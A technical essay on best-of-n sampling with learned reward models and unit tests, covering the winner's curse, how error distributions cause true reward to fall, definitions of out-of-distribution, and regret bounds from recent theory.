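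The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page quotes their simplest example. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 16 options the average disappointment would be 1.77, and with 1,000 it would be 3.24. All the estimates are equally accurate and none of the options is unfamiliar, so the error of 0.85 comes entirely from picking the highest estimate.

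The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. In a 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their simulated figures but kept this conclusion. As a remedy, they propose Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls unreliable estimates further. For best-of-n, this changes the winner only if some scores are less reliable than others, because equally unreliable scores shrink in proportion and keep their order.

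The winner's curse explains why winning scores are too high, but it doesn't explain overoptimization, which is a fall in true reward. In the example, the chosen option is worth zero, the same as an option picked at random. To explain a fall, we need to know how true reward varies across the ranking.

### Calculating the curve from ordinary responses

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of base policy responses at score percentile u, and V(n) the average true reward of best-of-n winners. Weighting Q by the density of the winner's percentile from the previous section gives:

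V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Q depends only on the base policy, the reward model and the true reward, and n affects only the weights. Anyone who scores and labels enough ordinary responses can therefore work out the best-of-n curve without running best-of-n. The equation also has no term for the reward model's training data.

Suppose a language model writes five answers to a maths problem and a reward model scores them. The answers, ordered from lowest score to highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. An answer picked at random is right 40% of the time. If we draw two of the five and keep the higher-scoring one, it is right for five of the ten pairs, or 50% of the time. Accuracy falls to 40% with three draws, 20% with four and zero with all five. It rises and then falls even though the five answers and their scores stay the same.

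Gui and colleagues also derive the effect of one more candidate:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The extra candidate makes a difference only if it outscores the current winner. The true reward then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's percentile and the new winner's. For each percentile u, the first n candidates all fall below it with probability uⁿ, and the new one lands above it with probability 1 − u, so the slope of Q at u contributes to the change in V with weight uⁿ(1 − u). Because this weight is never negative, V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the slope of Q matters most near the 94th percentile for n = 16 and near the 99.9th for n = 1,000.

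Large errors don't necessarily make Q fall. In an example of Wahi's, the reward model adds the same constant to every response's true reward. This makes every score wrong but preserves the true ranking, so best-of-n never does any harm.

Gui and colleagues prove that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same or keeps moving in one direction, so developers can safely stop at the first n where another candidate no longer helps. V can have more than one turning point, so the stronger claim by Khalaf and colleagues, that it has at most one for any bounded true reward, is not quite right. Suppose that all responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th are correct, and the rest are wrong. Accuracy then rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% at n = 45, and climbs back to 63% at n = 1,000.

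### How the distribution of errors shapes the curve

Whether Q falls depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that half of all responses are correct, and that the score is 1 for a correct response or 0 for an incorrect one, plus a random error. There are two ways to explain a very high score: a correct response with a large error, or an incorrect response with an error that is larger still by 1. The better explanation depends on how quickly the probability of an error drops as the error gets larger. The table shows the chance that a response with a given score is correct:

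| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error | Gaussian error, wider for incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | about 0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | about 0% |

In the first three columns, the error is independent of whether the response is correct and has a scale of 1. In the last column, its standard deviation is 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for incorrect ones.

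With independent Gaussian error, an extra 1 of error becomes less plausible as the score rises, so a higher score is always better evidence that the response is correct. V(n) therefore never falls, and it approaches the best possible true reward. It rises slowly because the winning score grows slowly with n. The median top score among 1,000 responses is only about 4.

A Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each additional unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor. Once the score is above 1, a higher score is no further evidence that the answer is correct. Accuracy levels off at 73%, and sampling more candidates neither raises nor lowers it.

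The heavy-tailed column uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, under which very large errors are much more common. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the response is correct. Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy in this case peaks at n = 11. By their formula for large n, it is about 58% for n = 1,000 and 52% for n = 100,000, falling back towards the base policy's 50%.

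Gui and colleagues also show that if errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of true rewards. For any other shape of independent error, there is some mix of good and bad responses for which a higher score sometimes indicates a lower expected true reward. Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors in an otherwise Gaussian mixture eventually brings true reward back to the average, although a smaller share delays the decline to a larger n.

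*Catastrophic Goodhart* finds a similar divide for reinforcement learning. With light-tailed error, unlike the heavy-tailed case described earlier, the best policies can reach arbitrarily high true reward as the KL penalty is loosened. The paper also measures the tails of real reward models, and the results are consistent with light-tailed error. It warns that future reward sources may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in other real-world quantities.

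True reward can decline even with light tails, as the last column of the table shows. In a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of the probability of a score s falls with s² divided by the variance, while a higher true reward only contributes a term proportional to s. At high enough scores, a difference in variance therefore always outweighs a difference in true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that the true reward of the selected responses then converges to the level with the most variable errors. If that is the lowest level, best-of-n ends up worse than picking a response at random. In one of their simulations where true reward fell, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

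### When incorrect responses overtake correct ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* estimates how large n must be for this to happen. Suppose that the scores of correct responses have mean μc and standard deviation σc, that those of incorrect responses have mean μw and standard deviation σw, and that both are Gaussian. The highest of n Gaussian draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the two maxima are equal when:

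μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

n* depends only on the gap between the means divided by the gap between the standard deviations, and it is extremely sensitive to that ratio. When σc is 1 and σw is 1.5, means that are 1 apart give a ratio of 2 and an n* of about 7. n* rises to 90 if the means are 1.5 apart and to nearly 3,000 if they are 2 apart. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore move the start of the decline from a value of n that developers routinely use to one they are unlikely to try.

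The formula gives a rough scale, not the exact peak. In the case where n* is 90 and half of all responses are correct, direct calculation gives an accuracy of 50% at n = 1, a peak of about 76% around n = 10, and then about 70% at n = 90, roughly 50% at n = 1,000, and under 30% at n = 10,000. Accuracy starts to fall well before n*, but best-of-n still beats the base policy for some way beyond it.

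Best-of-n accuracy depends on different properties of the reward model at small and large n. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy whenever a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, which is close to what developers measure on held-out comparisons. Accuracy at large n depends on the upper tail of the scores, where incorrect responses can outnumber correct ones even if the reward model's average accuracy is good.

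### Whether a fall in true reward implies a distribution shift

Gao and colleagues drew on a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to interpret the fall in their own experiments. One of its categories, regressional Goodhart, covers scores that equal the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are both Gaussian with a mean of zero, then:

average true reward at a given score = score × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

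If true reward and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, half of each score is noise on average. Best-of-64 winners then have an average score of 3.31 and an average true reward of 1.66, compared with 2.34 under a perfect reward model. At n = 1,000, the average true reward is 2.29, compared with 3.24 under a perfect reward model. Noise of this kind therefore reduces the benefit of selection but never reverses it.

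Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward fall. They concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They expected the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves samples out of the reward model's training distribution and weakens the link between score and true reward. True reward fell less with larger reward models, and they took this as a sign that those models were more robust.

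A fall in true reward doesn't show that the outputs left the reward model's distribution. Gao and colleagues' formula requires the noise to be independent of the true reward, and either Gaussian or confined to a narrow range. If the noise is heavy-tailed, or if it is Gaussian but more variable for bad responses, true reward can fall even though each response's score stays the same. Larger reward models may also show a smaller fall simply because their errors are smaller or less variable, including on ordinary responses. Gao and colleagues may still be right about the cause, but they would need evidence other than the shape of the curve.

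### Unit tests have no training distribution

Selection can also fail when the score doesn't come from a trained model, as with unit tests. Programmers write these tests by hand, so there is no training distribution for a program to fall outside. But a test suite checks a program's output on only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass and be selected.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a language model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. If 20% of its programs are correct and pass, 5% are wrong but pass, and 75% fail, the first program to pass will be correct 80% of the time (20 out of 25). More attempts make a pass more likely but don't change the share of passing programs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, whose tests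 have limited coverage, no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

However, stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that their wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. A larger share of their passing programs can still be correct, because they write fewer wrong ones. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 69% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass, 95% of its passing programs are correct.

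In these examples accuracy levels off but doesn't fall. Stroebl and colleagues do find curves that bend downwards, but only after counting the harm of returning a wrong program. Suppose the model never solves a problem, but one attempt in 100 is wrong and still passes. With one attempt, the user almost always gets no program. With 100 attempts, the user gets a wrong one 63% of the time. If a wrong program is worse than none, the extra attempts leave the user worse off. They found that the best number of attempts was often below 10.

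Automatic marking in mathematics has a similar limitation. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that, at every n tested, automatic marking accepted some solutions that manual marking rejected. These false positives were more common on harder problems.

Unit tests show that selection can fail without any distribution shift in the score. Learned reward models may still fail for a different reason, because distribution shift can make a learned score inaccurate.

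### Why the score is wrong at the top

The equation for V(n) takes Q as given. It describes how selection collects errors, but doesn't explain why there are so many errors among the highest-scoring responses. Taking the maximum doesn't explain why a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, because the scores were already wrong before selection, as a result of training.

Scarce training data is an obvious candidate for the cause, since random comparisons rarely include two high-scoring responses. A reward model may overrate a response because its training data contained too few like it, and selection then finds this existing gap. Unit tests fit the pattern loosely. Selection can find a wrong program that passes because whoever wrote the tests didn't think of the input that would expose it.

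In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model labelled the training comparisons, always marking the response it scored higher as better, so there were no inconsistent human judges. The "noise" in the smaller reward models was whatever they had failed to learn, and it was the same each time they scored a given response. More training data led to higher true reward and less overoptimization. We would expect this if scarce data caused the errors on the highest-scoring responses, but more data also makes a reward model better on ordinary responses, so the result fits both explanations.

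Measuring the winners' errors doesn't show whether they come from selection or from a scarcity of similar responses in training. In the Gaussian example where quality and error have equal variances, the reward model overrates the average best-of-64 winner by 1.66 standard deviations, although its errors have the same distribution for responses of every quality. The winner's curse therefore predicts large errors among winners even without any scarcity. A fairer test would group responses by something other than score, such as length or method of solution, and check whether the reward model is less accurate on the groups that were rare in training.

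Some evidence does suggest that unfamiliar inputs can bend Q downwards. When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the same maths answers without the questions and in a different chat format, accuracy began to fall at a much smaller n. The candidates and the selection rule were the same, so the decline must have come from a change in how the reward model scored the answers.

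## What "no distribution shift" can mean

The dispute over whether best-of-n causes a distribution shift is partly about what "in-distribution" means. Someone who says there is no shift may mean only that best-of-n never returns a response the base policy couldn't have generated. A listener may take this to mean that the reward model's scores are as accurate as usual. Researchers use the term in both senses and in several others, and best-of-n outputs meet only some of these definitions.

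### How researchers define out-of-distribution

The simplest definition counts data as out-of-distribution if they come from any distribution other than the one that produced the training data. Farquhar and Gal criticise this definition in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, and warn that people who use the term loosely may believe they have made progress on unfamiliar data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. The definition is too broad for best-of-n because two distributions differ if any probability differs. Best-of-n outputs are therefore out-of-distribution from n = 2 onwards, however good the reward model is. A common refinement counts an input as out-of-distribution only if it has a low density under the training distribution.

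Other definitions depend on the labels. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. If a classifier trained on photographs of food receives sketches of food, the inputs have changed but the same labels still apply, which is a covariate shift. If it receives a selfie, none of its labels is right, which is a semantic shift. Most research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs is about semantic shift, and developers usually expect a model to cope with covariate shift. A reward model outputs a number instead of choosing a class, so selection can't produce a response that has no correct label, and best-of-n outputs are never out-of-distribution in this mainstream sense. Yang and colleagues also allow a stricter reading for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where developers may want a model to reject anything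 that departs from its training data.

Arora, Huang and He's *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports little agreement on a formal definition of out-of-distribution text. The paper compares two kinds of detector on 14 pairs of English datasets. Detectors based on how probable a language model finds the text did better when the text's background, such as its genre, had changed, while those based on a classifier's confidence did better when the meaning had changed. So even in practice, whether a text counts as unfamiliar depends on the detector.

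Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the term ambiguous and show why with brightened photographs. An image classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. There is no obvious level at which the photographs stop being in-distribution. They write that, strictly speaking, only the training examples are in-distribution beyond doubt.

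Guérin and colleagues suggest a less ambiguous test, in which a set of inputs is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. The result depends on the model as well as the data, and the test applies only to sets, not to single inputs. They would rather detect wrong predictions directly than ask whether inputs are out-of-distribution, because a model can be wrong about familiar inputs and right about unfamiliar ones.

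Their test can classify best-of-n winners as out-of-distribution even when the noise in the scores is the same for every response. In the earlier Gaussian example, where true reward and noise have equal variance, the reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly. If we run best-of-64 twice on the same prompt and use the reward model to compare the two winners, it is right only about 63% of the time, because the winners are closer together in score. With a threshold of 70%, the winners would count as out-of-distribution. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the comparisons have become harder rather than that the responses have become less familiar.

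### Six claims about best-of-n

"No distribution shift" can stand for at least six more precise claims:

| Claim | Does it hold for best-of-n? |
|---|---|
| The winners stay within the base policy's support | Yes, for every n |
| The candidates have the same distribution as the reward model's training responses | Only if the language model, prompts and sampling settings match |
| The winners have the same density as the candidates | Not for n > 1, unless all scores tie |
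| The density ratio between winners and candidates has a limit | Yes, it is at most n |
| The true reward of a given response stays the same | Yes |
| The average error on winners equals the held-out error | Not in general, so developers have to measure it |

Some researchers write about support when they seem to mean density. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller n as a way "to stay on-support", but the winner is always in the base policy's support, whatever the value of n. Huang and colleagues are concerned that a larger n draws more candidates from the low-density tail of the base policy's distribution, where they expect the reward model to make more errors.

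Theoretical work often assumes that the reward model is accurate on the candidates. Sriraman and Block write that developers train reward models on "typical" outputs, and they formalise this by assuming that the reward model is accurate on samples from the base policy. Huang and colleagues also define the reward model's error as an average over base policy responses. These are assumptions about how developers collected the training data, and using best-of-n does not make them true.

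The winners keep the density of the candidates only if every response the base policy writes to a prompt gets the same score. This can happen when a question has one short answer and the model gives it every time. How the software breaks ties also matters. Wahi's definition of best-of-n picks at random among the top scorers, so when all the candidates tie, the winner is an ordinary response. If the software returned the shortest tied response instead, the winners would be shorter than ordinary responses even though the reward model scored them all the same.

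### Why this is covariate shift

Best-of-n causes covariate shift, which means that the frequency of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. Selection changes how often users see each response. But an answer with an algebra mistake has the same mistake whether it was the only candidate or the winner out of 1,000, and a judge with the same standards would give it the same label.

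In other situations, the correct label for a response can change. An answer naming Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa was right until February 2018 and has been wrong since. A reward model trained before then would have learned a label that is no longer correct, and more data from the same period would not help. Selection can't change which label is correct, so labels that developers collected on ordinary responses remain valid for winners, even if few of those labels cover the responses that win most often.

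Covariate shift does no harm if the reward model scores every response correctly. If the model is imperfect, its average error rises when selection favours the kinds of response it scores less accurately, and falls when selection favours the kinds it scores more accurately. We can't tell which will happen just from knowing that best-of-n is a covariate shift.

Sriraman and Block question whether a true reward exists. If people only ever compare responses, it is unclear that any particular number is the real quality of one response. The claim that labels stay the same still holds when restated for comparisons, because the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B doesn't depend on how the two were selected.

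Their doubt matters more for how we define error. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared difference between a score and the true reward, but best-of-n still chooses the same winner. They prefer to count how often the reward model and the true reward rank two base policy responses differently, with a pair counting as half if only one of the two rankings has a tie. Suppose a reward model always gives ten times the true reward. Its squared error is large, and largest on the best responses, so the error is higher on winners than on ordinary responses. But it never misorders a pair, so best-of-n always returns the best candidate. Before comparing the error on winners with the held-out error, developers need to choose a measure that reflects mistakes in selection.

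### Ordinary likelihood, extreme score

A response's score can be unrelated to its probability under the base policy, so a response with an extreme score need not be an improbable one. Suppose we generate 1,000 sequences of 100 fair coin tosses and keep the one with the most heads. It will typically have about 66 heads, and fewer than one sequence in 1,000 has at least that many. Yet every exact sequence, including the one we kept, has the same probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

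A language model's responses differ in probability, but the reward model's score does not measure that probability. Suppose that, for some prompt, the score and the logarithm of a response's probability are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of −0.2, so that higher-scoring responses tend to be slightly less probable. The best of 64 responses then scores, on average, 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than about 99% of responses. Its log probability averages only 0.47 standard deviations below the mean, and about a third of ordinary responses are less probable than that. If the correlation were positive, the highest-scoring response would be more probable, on average, than an ordinary one.

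A detector that looks for improbable text would therefore miss most of the change. Zhang and Wischik write in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection* that treating low-density inputs as out-of-distribution has failed in deep learning more generally. They argue that the principled approach is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under two distributions. For best-of-n, this is the density ratio between the best-of-n distribution and the base policy, which depends only on a response's score percentile when scores don't tie. Two responses at the same percentile are equally strong evidence of selection, even if one is a million times more probable than the other under the base policy.

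Other standard detectors have related weaknesses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) examines detectors that measure how far an input's internal features are from those seen in training. These are unreliable because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have very similar features. The paper also examines detectors that use uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity, and these fail when a model is confidently wrong. A padded answer made of ordinary sentences could pass both kinds of check and still get too high a score.

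### One response and many responses

It is often clear whether a set of responses is in-distribution but unclear whether a single response is. A fair coin will, on rare occasions, produce a sequence with 66 heads, but a hundred sequences with about 66 heads each could not realistically have come from ordinary tosses. Similarly, the base policy in the earlier example writes a flattering response 1% of the time, so we can't say that one such response is outside its distribution. But a batch of 100 responses that includes 63 flattering ones is clearly not an ordinary sample.

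If we know each winner's score percentile, we can calculate how many winners it takes to detect selection. A best-of-2 winner typically multiplies the odds that selection took place by about 1.2, the exponential of the KL divergence of 0.19 nats. Starting from even odds, it takes about 36 winners to reach 1,000 to 1. A best-of-64 winner typically multiplies the odds by about 24, so three are enough.

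People on both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same system. A developer who inspects one winning output may find nothing that was absent from the reward model's training data, while another who inspects a thousand may find that most are of a kind that made up 1% of that data. If users read every winning output, the proportions in the set determine how often they get a bad one.

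### When the training responses come from another model

So far, the comparison has been between winners and the base policy. The reward model's accuracy depends on its training responses, which may have come from elsewhere. The total change then has two factors:

winner density / training density = (winner density / base density) × (base density / training density)

Best-of-n limits only the first factor, which is at most n. The second can be any size and doesn't depend on n. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses use a certain format, compared with 0.01% of the training responses. The format is already 100 times as common as in training at n = 1, and at n = 16 it could be up to 1,600 times as common. Different prompts or a higher sampling temperature can cause the same kind of mismatch even if the language model is the same.

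Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses on responses unlike its training data. They defined support token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained a next-token predictor alongside the reward model, on the same training responses. A token is supported if the predictor gives it a probability above zero given the preceding text, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

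The predictor never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so their algorithm uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000 instead. A response is therefore "unsupported" if at least one of its tokens was very improbable, which again describes density. This test is strict for long responses. If one token in 1,000 falls below the threshold, about a third of 400-token responses are unsupported.

Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model in place of human judges. It relabelled 30,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on the results. They then used reinforcement learning to train Alpaca-7B, a small open model, against these scores, and collected the responses it wrote along the way. They paired each one with the original model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the small reward model preferred the same response as the large one. Guessing would be right about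 half the time. The experiment, repeated with different random seeds, gave these accuracies:

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The reward model was about as accurate on supported responses as on its held-out test set. Dai and colleagues conclude that their token test is a good indicator of whether a response is out-of-distribution for the reward model.

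The results show that a reward model can be much less accurate on responses unlike its training data, but they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliarity. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the share of unsupported responses grew during training, so some of the errors may come from optimisation against the score. The experiment also didn't use best-of-n. A cleaner test would apply the same split to candidates from the base policy, before any selection or optimisation for score.

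### Scoring a stronger model's solutions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, used best-of-n and applied their reward models to language models that had not written the training responses. The reward models score each step of a mathematical solution. To label a step, they had a language model continue from it 16 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Their own method gives extra weight to the successful continuations. In best-of-n, each solution receives the score of its lowest-scoring step.

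They built one training set with the language model Mistral-MetaMath-7B and another with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives the accuracy of their method on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column is the share of the errors at n = 1 that best-of-64 removed:

| Base policy | Source of reward model's training data | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 64 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
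| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same model | 29.4% | 34.8% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same model | 42.8% | 50.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 57.0% | 12% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 12% |

Even the mismatched reward models helped, but they removed a smaller share of the errors. The difference was larger on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Best-of-64 removed 52% and 44% of the errors there for the two matched pairs, but 21% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL with a reward model trained on Mistral's solutions.

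Reward models that gave one score to a whole solution did worse under the mismatch. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% at n = 4 to 88.1% at n = 64, which is no better than a single answer. When the same type of reward model was trained on data from the base policy, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising up to n = 64. On the MATH problems, accuracy under the mismatch peaked at 55.2% and then fell to 53.4%, a difference of only nine problems.

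Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may only capture the behaviour of the weaker model. It has learned to give low scores to steps from which the weaker model usually fails, but a stronger model might complete the solution correctly from the same steps. If so, this is more than a covariate shift, because the label on a step is the chance that a particular language model will solve the problem from there, so the correct label changes with the model. The correctness of a finished solution, by contrast, doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

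The comparison is only suggestive, because the matched and mismatched tests used different base policies. The stronger models had fewer errors left to remove, and those errors may have been on harder problems. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, someone would have to train a second reward model on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's own solutions and compare the two reward models on the same candidates.

Developers can check for a mismatch without running best-of-n. They can sample pairs of responses from the base policy, label them, and compare the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on held-out comparisons. If the two sets are about equally hard to judge, a large gap in accuracy means the reward model was already outside its training distribution at n = 1. Reducing n won't close that gap, but training on new comparisons from the base policy might.

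## What a small average error guarantees about the selected output

The in-distribution view has its most favourable case when a developer has fixed any mismatch and the reward model's average error is small over base policy responses, since the candidates come from that same distribution. Theorists have bounded how much true reward best-of-n can still lose in this case, and their guarantees all weaken as n grows.

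### From average error to the error of the winners

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its mean squared error under the base policy:

ε² = average over base policy responses of (score − true reward)²

The square root of this, ε, is the root-mean-square error, which has the same units as the reward but gives large errors extra weight. Scores and true rewards below both run from 0 to 1.

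The average error of the winners is the base policy average of each response's error times its density ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of any product: it is at most the square root of the average square of one factor times the average square of the other. So:

average error of the winners ≤ √(mean squared density ratio × ε²)

The mean squared density ratio, as calculated earlier, is n²/(2n − 1) for continuous scores, and ties can only lower it. Huang and colleagues use the simpler ceiling of n, which turns the right-hand side into √(n × ε²). With ε = 0.05, the sharper version gives:

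| n | Limit on the winners' average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 0.57 |
| 800 | 1.00 |

No error can exceed 1 on this scale, so beyond roughly n = 800 the limit rules nothing out.

These limits are much lower than the earlier one, which was n times the average absolute error, or 0.8 for an error of 0.05 at n = 16. They are lower because a root-mean-square error of 0.05 is a stricter condition. Under it, the reward model can be off by the full 1 on at most 0.25% of responses, compared with 5% when the average absolute error is 0.05.

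Some reward models reach the limit, because Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when the error is proportional to the density ratio. At n = 64, such a model has almost no error on most responses, but its error rises to 0.56 on the highest-scoring ones. An error spread evenly would be 0.05 everywhere, so two reward models with the same ε can differ more than fivefold in their average error on the best-of-64 winners.

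### Coverage and the two-term bound

A small error on the winners is not enough for a good result, because the candidates may not include a good response. Huang and colleagues therefore compare best-of-n with a better policy, the comparator, and call the difference in average true reward the regret. How hard it is to match the comparator depends on coverage, which is how often the base policy writes the kinds of response that the comparator writes. They measure it by a coefficient:

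C = average over the comparator's responses of (comparator probability / base probability)

A higher C means worse coverage. If 10% of the base policy's answers are correct, and the comparator produces only those answers in the same relative proportions, then each correct answer is ten times as likely under the comparator, so C = 10.

For rewards from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that once n is at least about C × log(1/ε²):

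regret ≤ C × log(1/ε²) / n + √(n × ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term, the limit on the winners' error, grows with n.

The proof compares best-of-n with a hypothetical rejection sampler that accepts each of the same n candidates with a probability proportional to its comparator probability divided by its base probability. If n is large compared with C, the sampler almost always accepts a candidate, and the accepted candidate is distributed almost like the comparator's outputs. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate, so its output never scores lower than the sampler's. Its output can have a lower true reward only if the reward model scored the sampler's output too low or the best-of-n output too high. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the first kind of error contributes about √(C × ε²) and the second at most √(n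 × ε²).

The best n balances the two terms and grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3). The regret at that n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves regret proportional to ε. To cut the bound to a tenth, a developer using best-of-n would need to make ε about 32 times smaller, compared with 10 times smaller for the best possible method.

The theorem is more useful as a description of this trade-off than as a guarantee for a real system. With C = 10, ε = 0.05 and every omitted constant set to 1, the two terms always add up to at least about 1, which is the largest possible regret. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

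A stronger result holds when the ratio of comparator to base probability has a low maximum as well as a low average. The first term becomes exp(−n / maximum ratio), which shrinks much faster as n grows. In the example with 10% correct answers, the ratio is 10 for every answer the comparator writes, so the maximum is also 10. With the constants again set to 1, the bound falls to about 0.32 near n = 30. When the maximum ratio is low, best-of-n matches the best possible method apart from a logarithmic factor.

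When quality is a matter of degree, the average ratio of comparator probability to base probability can be far below the maximum. In one of Huang and colleagues' constructions, an infinite list of responses, each response has a quarter of the previous one's base probability but half of its comparator probability, so the ratio doubles at every step until they cap it. If the cap comes after 20 steps, the average ratio is about 8 and the maximum is about a million.

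### A reward model built to defeat best-of-n

Huang and colleagues also show that the growing second term is real. For any n, they construct a base policy, a true reward and a reward model with an error of at most ε on which best-of-n has a regret proportional to √(n × ε²). The simplest version has three responses. For n = 64, ε = 0.05 and C = 10, it works out as:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Score |
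|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.89 |
| Flawed | 0.8% | 0.6 | 1 |

The comparator always returns the best response. Best-of-64 returns the flawed one whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 39% of the time. The flawed response is worse by 0.4, so the regret is about 0.16. The upper limit on the winners' average error was 0.28, so the regret in this simple example is more than half that limit.

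The flawed response can have such an inflated score because it is rare. Its squared error is 0.16, but it makes up only one response in 128, so it adds 0.00125 to ε². A response half as common could have twice the squared error and add the same amount.

Despite this lower bound, the regret from a single reward model can level off as n grows. In the example above, almost every selected output is the flawed response by n = 1,000, and the regret stays at 0.4 from then on. To produce a larger regret at a larger n, the construction needs a different reward model that gives a rarer response a more inflated score. At n = 400, for instance, it can use a response with a true reward of 0, a score of 1 and a base probability of one in 800.

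A further theorem shows that tuning n cannot solve the problem. For every n, there is a case with good average coverage in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about ε^(2/3). If n is small, the candidates don't include enough good responses for any method to match the comparator, and if n is large, a response with an inflated reward estimate wins. Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic algorithm that avoids this loss. Their lower limit on regret for any method is a quarter of √(C × ε²), which is 0.05 for C = 16 and ε = 0.05.

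These theorems allow the error to be on any responses, provided that the average is small. None of them assumes that the reward model is worse on unfamiliar responses. In the worst case, the error is concentrated on the responses that best-of-n selects. Scarce training data is one reason a real reward model might have errors on those responses, but the bound is the same whatever the reason.

### Counting wins instead of adding up rewards

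Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-n looks suboptimal partly because of what Huang and colleagues chose to measure. They judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true reward than an ordinary base policy response, with ties counting as half. For the reward model, they use the pairwise error described earlier, the share of random pairs that the scores and the true reward order differently. Call this share d. Without constant factors, their upper bound is:

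loss of win rate ≤ n × d × log(1/d) + coverage shortfall

The first term comes from the ceiling on the density ratio. If the reward model misorders a share d of random pairs, it misorders a share of at most n × d of the pairs that match a winner with an ordinary response. The coverage shortfall is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base probability, where M is n / log(1/d). For example, if half of the comparator's responses are of a kind that makes up 1% of base responses, then at M = 20, M times the base probability is 20%, which leaves a shortfall of 30 percentage points. At M = 50, it is 50%, so there is no shortfall.

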